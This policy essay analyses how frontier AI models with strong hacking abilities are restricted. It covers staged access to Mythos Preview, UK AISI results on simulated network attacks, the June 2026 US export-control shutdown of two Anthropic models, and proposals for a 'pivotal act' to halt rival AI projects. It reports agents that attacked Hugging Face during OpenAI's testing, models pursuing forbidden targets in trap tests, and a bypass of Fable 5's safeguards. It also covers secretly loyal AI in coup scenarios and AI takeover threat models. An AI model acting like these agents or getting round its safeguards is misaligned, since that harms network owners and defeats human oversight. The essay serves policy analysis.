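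However, choosing customers carefully does not stop a model from attacking systems on its own initiative. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own test. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment for that attack, and argue that the debate over public release pays too little attention to how companies run their models. OpenAI says it has dealt with both dangers. It tested its models with traps modelled on the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none.

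### What independent tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best public evidence on Mythos Preview from outside Anthropic. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which succeeded six times in ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

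| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed, February 2026) | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested (closed, April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models tested by July 2026 (closed) | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The simulation is easier than a real attack on a careful company because nobody defends the network and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Plenty of hospitals and local councils probably have weakly defended networks, so the threat is real even if the model can attack only those.

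An attacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines these two abilities separately. It combines about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, and finds Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given out free computing credits, worth about $2 million per member if it divided them evenly among the first fifty, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. Mythos Preview gave the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, one minor flaw and four false alarms. The evidence supports restricting help with exploiting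 flaws more than restricting searches for them.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Members reported large benefits. In the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious flaws that members had found in their software in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic chose which results to publicise, but Mozilla's repairs are good evidence that the benefits were real.

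Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Security researchers, mostly from six independent firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62.4% as both genuine and serious. If the rest are similar, the true total is

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870.

By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had repaired 75, or about 14%. Many of the reports were recent, so the share should have risen later. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Giving defenders a few extra months of exclusive access may help very little if the maintainers are volunteers with no spare time to repair flaws. Funding maintainers could help them more than a longer restriction would. Anthropic has since set up a $35 million fund for open-source security,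 though it pays out in credits for using Claude.

### How long the head start lasts

Kimi K3 is the best test so far of how quickly open-weight models catch up. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed it together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 completed the attack on The Last Ones once, and CAISI (2026) concluded that this ability was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models". Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete the attack, about three and a half months earlier.

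Kimi K3 still trailed Mythos Preview. Its average of 17 steps was close to that of Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. The gap was wider in exploitation. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model. But Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

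Ten attempts are also too few for a precise comparison, since one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the scores of other models. Testing the American models without safeguards makes them look more dangerous than the versions sold to the public. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

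In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that earlier open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Counting from April, the same lag would mean that an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against using its figures this way, because nobody knew whether open models could repeat such a large jump. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within six to twelve months.

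Anthropic's lead over its closed competitors was even shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, roughly matched an early version of Mythos Preview, though Epoch AI found it well behind the version that Glasswing members received. By July, four closed models on public sale had completed The Last Ones with their safeguards off. Anthropic's restriction therefore gave defenders months of extra time, and it would have given them less if OpenAI and others had sold similar models without safeguards.

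### Excluding customers because of their owners

AI companies also turn customers away for reasons largely unrelated to the danger of a particular model. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries it doesn't serve, such as China. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or work with the intelligence services, and that they might use Anthropic's models to build competing ones. This fits Anthropic's wider case for keeping democracies ahead in AI.

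The exclusion covers every Claude model, including those Anthropic considers safe for the general public. It is a crude test of risk, because it treats a Chinese-owned shoe retailer in Singapore the same as an arms manufacturer. A milder rule could let low-risk firms use weaker models under the usual monitoring, though that wouldn't address Anthropic's worry about copying.

OpenAI decided to cut off Cursor, a popular coding tool, after a domestic competitor bought it. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end its contract with Cursor on 12 November and wouldn't supply it with future models. The contract gave OpenAI a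 limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to obey its terms of use, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It added that it had a new responsibility to make sure customers used Astra properly, but it cited no misuse through Cursor itself. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, points out that programmers can keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts. This suggests that OpenAI objected more to its business partner than to the use of its models in Cursor. IDC also thinks the decision strengthens Codex, OpenAI's competing product.

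Either company may have good reasons for these exclusions. But a business that relies on Claude or on OpenAI's models in Cursor could lose them through a change of owner, even if it has done nothing dangerous. OpenAI at least gave Cursor about eleven weeks' notice, which it said was the maximum its contract allowed.

### Warnings that also sell

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, argues that the danger from Mythos was overstated and that Anthropic isn't the first to use grave warnings for public relations. He notes that hackers have used automated tools to find flaws for years and that at least four other countries have hacking skills close to America's. He thinks mandatory safety standards for software would do more good than restricting AI models.

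Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that developers have a financial motive for restricting their models. Developers need enormous investment to train new models, and none has a lasting advantage over the others, so each has to keep persuading investors that its technology is exceptional. Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell helps a developer make that case and attract investment for the next one.

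Selective access also makes money. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The subsidies may protect a water company that couldn't otherwise afford the tools, and may also make it a long-term customer.

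The independent tests weaken part of this criticism. AISI, which doesn't sell Claude, found a large improvement in attacks on simulated networks. Epoch AI concluded, after weighing the objections, that the abilities weren't just hype. Lewis is also too quick to say that AI has produced no real examples of harm, since the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025 was one. His point about software standards is stronger, because most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found predate the model.

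The objection about competition is harder to answer. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and both had access to Mythos Preview from the first day. A smaller competitor could have better engineers and still lose customers because it couldn't get the model. Since August, Anthropic has been helping partners build Mythos 5 into products they sell, which spreads the protection but may increase the commercial advantage of being a partner. Any security company can register its interest, but Anthropic decides which companies get access.

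### Exclusive access and the risk of a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that exclusive access to very advanced AI could let a few company executives or officials seize control of a state, even an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A small group with AI systems that could do these people's jobs would need far fewer allies.

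They see exclusive access as one of the main ways this could happen. Once AI can do AI research, the leading project might pull far ahead of its rivals. Its leaders could then keep the best systems to themselves, citing security or productivity, and use them to design weapons, plan political strategy or hack into military robots. They wouldn't need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. They could also make later AI systems secretly loyal to them, and people with weaker systems might not be able to detect it.

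The argument by Davidson and his co-authors shows how withholding a model for a sound reason could become dangerous as models improve. When a company withholds a model because it is good at hacking, its own staff can still use it, and the public has to trust the company to supervise them. For this reason, Forethought recommends security measures that work even against senior executives. The argument is about AI far more capable than today's, so it doesn't show that anyone could use Mythos Preview to overthrow a government.

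It also recommends sharing advanced capabilities with several independent groups, which Project Glasswing partly does. By June about 200 organisations had access, including competitors of Anthropic with good reason to report anything suspicious. Keeping the model entirely inside Anthropic would have concentrated power more. Publishing the weights would have concentrated it least, but given the same abilities to every criminal group with enough chips to run the model.

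### The case for releasing in stages, and who checks it

The best argument for staged release is that a company can widen access later but can't undo an attack. AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders, and Mozilla used that time well. The argument is weaker for organisations that never get access. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had given access to about 200. Updates from those organisations and researchers protect many others, but they don't fix custom software, such as a program written for a single hospital.

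Someone also has to decide when each stage of a staged release ends. Anthropic said in April that it would release models of this class widely once its safeguards were strong enough, and two months later it judged for itself that Fable 5 met that standard. AISI tests what models can do, which helps outsiders judge whether a restriction responds to a real danger, but it doesn't decide who gets access.

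The companies decide who is admitted. OpenAI reviews applications to its programme and warns that approval isn't automatic. Anthropic says it has expanded Glasswing in collaboration with the US government, which provides some outside influence, but it hasn't explained whether officials can veto a member or insist on one. Nor has it mentioned in its announcements any independent appeal for organisations it rejects. A government in Africa or Latin America that wanted access to protect its power grid would have to persuade an American company, and perhaps American officials, to admit it.

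A fairer system could keep the list of members confidential where naming them would help attackers, while letting an outside panel check the list against published criteria and hear appeals. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be best placed to run this work, but the three access levels it introduced in October are still part of its own programme.

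## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 after deciding that it was safe enough for the general public. Three days later, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department overruled that decision. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the less restricted version for approved defenders. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days.

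### From voluntary review to compulsory licence

Ten days earlier, the government had announced a much gentler procedure. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to show their models to the government before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models had enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.

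Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The signed order stated that its framework did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models, but this clause did not affect licensing powers under other laws, including export control law.

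Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, after US officials and others had spent several weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who say the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the executive order. Agencies had until August to write the framework that the release would have tested.

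The is-informed letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026), the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic disabled both models within hours and left its others running. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company believed the order was a misunderstanding.

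Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which allowed organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

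On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In his letter, seen by Reuters and reported by DW, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Access returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

### Is using a model an export?

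Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground does not easily explain an order that also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for requiring licences worldwide on that basis.

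Either ground requires something the law counts as an export or a similar transfer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) considers three candidates: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and any remote use of it.

Weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers (or its cloud suppliers') when a customer types a question, so a control on weights wouldn't affect ordinary users, though under the deemed-export rule it would affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Commerce took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's foreign employees, and did so only for Mythos 5.

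A more inventive theory treats the models' outputs as the exports. Export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable 5 wrote such information for a user in another country, that answer might be an export. The theory avoids the question of whether anyone has received the model, because the user has clearly received the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. The theory would also justify blocking only the dangerous answers. To ban harmless ones too, such as recipes and tax advice, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't tell the two apart.

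The theory that remote use counts as an export is the broadest and the hardest to defend. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. Fable 5 users see the model's answers but never its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it.

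The government could reply that anyone who can question a model can copy its abilities by distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. In response to this argument, the Harvard essay compares models to ordinary software. Programmers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, but giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect because distillation seems to be happening on a large scale. Still, a rule against distillation would limit how many questions a customer can ask, and wouldn't need to bar customers such as a French hospital altogether.

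Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. But Anthropic could hardly have relied on that reading with criminal penalties at stake.

### The bill that would have settled it

In January 2026 the House of Representatives had tried to give BIS clear power over remote use by passing the Remote Access Security Act, 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The main worry was Chinese companies renting advanced chips. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in the debate that existing export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

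The US Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* covers a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US jurisdiction if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The debate was mostly about chips, but one co-sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, also mentioned remote access to tools designed for offensive hacking. Officials later described an unlocked Fable 5 in similar terms.

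The bill weakens the government's case, because Congress would have little reason to grant a power that BIS already had, though legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said only that existing law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. The bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in late June, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its rule on rented chips in November.

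Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded any power Congress had given the Commerce Department. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had used that doctrine in February to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which restored the company's access but left the department free to use the same legal theory again.

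### Two accounts of the danger

Officials and Anthropic agree that researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about what the workaround made possible and how Anthropic responded. Officials gave their side largely through Fox Business and Politico. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Politico. Anthropic's side comes from its public statements and people close to the company.

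| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass unlocked | The full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | A few minor software flaws, already known, which other public models could also find |
| Who found it | Amazon and five other companies | As far as Anthropic knew, the government had received one report |
| How Anthropic responded | It brushed off the concerns, and officials begged for hours | It replied within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything |
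| Why the order followed | It was a last resort | The government acted on a misunderstanding |

The differing accounts of the phone calls may be compatible. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials first asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details. David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Anthropic could have declined to withdraw the model but offered to fix the flaw, and each side would then remember a different part of the conversation.

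Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic hadn't mentioned this in its 12 June statement. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

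There has been less outside checking. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That view carries some weight because the order came from the same department. But this is Anthropic's summary, and it concerns the safeguards in general, not how much harm this particular bypass could do. The *New York Times* reported that some of the officials involved later considered the document that raised the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. In late July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

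Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global (2026), when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. If CAISI assessed the bypass before 12 June, publishing even a short summary of its assessment would greatly strengthen the government's case. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the flaw was better than the government's, but people who were not on the calls cannot tell who behaved badly on them.

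### The Pentagon, Amazon and OpenAI

The Trump administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months over the company's attempt to stop the armed forces from using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After talks broke down, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that would have effectively barred federal agencies and contractors from doing business with the company. Fortune (2026) dates the declaration to March, while Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* dates it to February.

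Anthropic sued, and a court blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction while the case continued. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that the Pentagon violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public stand. It thinks the June order may be further punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to that suspicion when he celebrated the order and said it proved he was right to kick Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

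This is evidence of hostility in the government, but Hegseth didn't issue the order. Kessler testified that is-informed letters don't need the Defense Department's formal approval. Officials also lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be unusual if they were pursuing a vendetta. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman mentions another explanation that was circulating, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. He thinks the real cause may never be known.

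Amazon's part is also hard to interpret. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the researchers' findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Kessler wouldn't confirm this and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown, but it also develops competing models. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks. A responsible partner should report a flaw whatever its interests, and it was the government's job to have someone with no stake check the report before acting on it.

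The government treated OpenAI more mildly. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, OpenAI faced no threat of prosecution, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. On 26 June, the day Commerce partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes these partners as government-approved, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their names with the government. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and, according to Axios, complained that such reviews were unsustainable.

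### How the order fares on the five questions

Mythos-class models pose a real danger. In April, the UK AI Security Institute showed that an earlier one could carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network. But the order was justified only if the bypass gave strangers something close to that ability, and the public evidence suggests it gave them much less. The danger named in the law, diversion to foreign military intelligence, may also be real, but the letter did not include an explanation of how it would happen.

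The shutdown prevented misuse of the two models while it lasted. It did little about the flaws described in Amazon's report, which people could find with models still on sale. It also hurt defenders. About 80 security executives and experts told Lutnick in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that the order had taken the best tools away from people who protect systems. Several of the signatories' employers probably used those tools, which gave the signatories an interest in the outcome, but the tests in Britain broadly support their claim about how quickly other models were catching up.

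The order may have produced one lasting improvement. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic might have fixed the flaw without the order.

Milder measures were available. Fable 5 already passed risky security requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic could have widened that filter for a few days while it worked on a fix. The government also had no obvious reason to include Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to approved partners. A way around Fable 5's safeguards would give those partners little they didn't already have.

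In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless makes the case for the government's action. If officials thought foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. That is a good defence of the first day or two, when officials couldn't be sure how bad the flaw was, but a much weaker defence of an 18-day suspension, because it was quick to check that other models could do the same things.

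The government applied the restriction unevenly across companies and technologies. A former US official called it "absurd" that Washington would sell advanced chips to China while stopping Canadians inside the United States from using a leading American model. Officials' best defense of treating OpenAI differently is that it cooperated and Anthropic didn't. If that is the reason, the order was partly a penalty for not cooperating, and a company's willingness to cooperate is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is.

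The controls ended sooner than most export controls do, but only because Lutnick changed his mind. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter had no expiry date and would have applied until BIS replaced it. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether he had judged all models by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. They also pointed out that the law on emerging technologies calls for consultation between agencies and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required.

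A senior official cited national security, gave no public reasons and acted at once, which was close to a pure attempt at securitisation in Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's terms. Much of the audience, including security experts and legislators from both parties, didn't accept the claim, which may help explain why the order was so short-lived.

### A kill switch against Europe?

European politicians of almost every persuasion saw the shutdown as proof that Europe depended too heavily on the United States. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative French presidential candidate, said that a nation relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". On the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. The European Commission called for technological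 sovereignty and said that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disputes the idea that Washington had used a kill switch against Europe. He notes that officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, Americans included. He argues that they singled out foreigners because export control, which works by nationality, was the only strong tool available. Sanctions law would have required the president to declare an emergency over a threat that came largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is designed to make companies produce things, not to take products off the market. The United States set a precedent in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely.

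He does not defend the order, and he thinks nationality is a poor guide to danger, since the order shut out a French engineer protecting a power grid but not an American criminal. He also thinks Europeans who said they were better off without such models were giving bad advice, because their banks and hospitals need help finding flaws before attackers do. He suspects that a European government with a credible warning would also have come under pressure to act.

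Christakis is probably right about the motive, though he relies on press accounts of private calls. His claim that the shutdown affected everyone equally holds only for the first two weeks. The US government may not have set out to exclude Europe, but the organisations that got Mythos 5 back on 26 June were American, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners.

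The government's power to cut off a model matters more to a European hospital than its motive for doing so. A week before the order, Trump had signed a memorandum saying that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which US national security depends. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then made Anthropic disable such systems for America's allies.

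### Who should be able to stop a release

Anthropic agrees that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay calling for compulsory outside testing and for a government power to stop the release of models that fail, with safeguards against political favouritism. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, said that Amodei's "fear mongering" had brought the order on him. That criticism has some merit, but supporting government oversight doesn't oblige a company to welcome every shutdown order an official issues.

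The case for such a power doesn't depend on Amazon's report. A company that has just launched a product loses money every day it is off sale, so it is badly placed to judge whether a newly discovered flaw is serious enough to withdraw it. Its customers can't judge either, and its competitors have reasons to exaggerate. If the flaw had unlocked Mythos 5's abilities, waiting a week for a committee could have let criminals into many poorly defended networks. Someone has to be able to act within hours, and in a democracy that should be a public body that answers to courts and legislators.

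Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, has the most detailed proposal for how this could work. He wants Congress to set up an independent agency, with CAISI as its technical core, that would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute threat later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to justify it in writing within 30 days, and a court could review the order. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

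The remedy would depend on what the agency found:

- for a narrow bypass, a repair and closer monitoring
- for a moderate increase in the risk of misuse, narrower access and more record-keeping
- for a dangerous ability with safeguards that people can get around, temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them
- for an acute threat to national security, an emergency order

The agency would have 72 hours to check one specific claim about a model it had already tested. In June, that would have meant seeing whether older models could do what Fable 5 had done, which shouldn't take a competent laboratory three days. The 30-day limit is less reassuring, because a temporary order could stay in force without written reasons for longer than the June shutdown lasted. Rasser's plan would help mostly through the early check and the graded remedies, which would make a complete shutdown over a minor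 flaw much less likely.

Rasser also sees CAISI's funding as a problem. It has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, while its British counterpart spends about ten times as much. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year. He acknowledges the objection that CAISI is too exposed to politics because the commerce secretary can remove its leaders at will, and he wants fixed terms and protected funding to reduce that exposure.

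Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step that needs no new law. BIS could publish the technical features that concern it and list models that have them in a temporary category of controlled items. Developers would at least know which features make a model subject to controls. This wouldn't settle whether remote use is an export, and the Remote Access Security Act would settle it only in part. The bill would require the Commerce Department to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations on remote access, but it doesn't mention letters to single companies, so the department might not have to tell the committees about another order like the one in June.

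Meanwhile, Anthropic's relationship with the government depends on promises. Anthropic has offered officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, a share of its computing power and advance copies of its reports on misuse. It presents most of this as an extension of work it was already doing. But it made the offer while the government controlled its two best products, so the offer is hard to call fully voluntary.

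The same is true of the framework in the June executive order. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but also that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. Amodei was still asking for a law in November.

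## Proposals for one AI project to stop all others

In June 2026 the US government took two models offline for 18 days. Some writers on AI risk have argued for going much further. They say the first group to build a safe and very powerful AI should use it to stop every other group in the world from building one. This is the most extreme argument from necessity in the field, because they believe the alternative is human extinction. Nobody has tried the proposal, so most of the evidence about it is indirect.

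### The pivotal act

The best-known version comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Yudkowsky thinks nobody is on course to align a very powerful system, which means making it reliably do what its builders intend. He thinks this even though he would accept an AI that did one crucial job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

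Slightly rearranged, his argument runs as follows:

1. A misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. People usually make technology safe by trial and error, but nobody would be left to learn from this error.
2. Many groups will be able to build one. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the first group can destroy the world, five more will be able to.
3. Persuasion won't stop them all. If every large developer held back, smaller ones would still get there later, unless progress in both hardware and software halted worldwide.
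4. A weak AI won't stop them either. Any system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to prevent other people from building a dangerous one.
5. So the first group with an AI that is both powerful and safe must use it to stop the rest.

Yudkowsky calls this last step a pivotal act. A participant in the online discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* checked with him and posted a correction saying that the term covers only good actions. His usual example is using tiny machines designed by the AI to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. He uses it to illustrate how much power a pivotal act requires. He says he doesn't advocate it, partly because an AI that hunted for chips all over the world would be needlessly hard to align. He also thinks every known pivotal act is politically unacceptable, and he chose an example he could disown, which leaves critics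 without an actual proposal to assess.

The first premise also has critics. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* points out that an AI which suddenly killed everyone in today's society would probably doom itself too, because people still run the power stations and chip factories. Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence would first build machinery that didn't depend on people. But if that took years, there might be warning signs and time for governments to react.

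The argument for a pivotal act also has an internal tension, because it assumes superintelligence is so hard to control that other groups will fail, yet it needs one group to succeed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) distinguishes people who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate everyone else from people who expect the AI to escape control and cause extinction. The two camps mostly agree about how fast AI will advance but disagree about whether its owners can control it. One group could succeed where the others fail if it were far more careful, but the harder alignment is, the less likely it is that anyone will ever be able to carry out the act safely. Yudkowsky accepts this, and most of his essay explains why he expects failure.

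### From one act to permanent control

Burning the world's chips once would only delay other projects, because governments would treat the group responsible as an enemy and rebuild the factories. A delay could still help. Another participant in the discussion about chip factories calculates that if AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. But to stop other projects for good, the group would need lasting control over who makes and uses chips.

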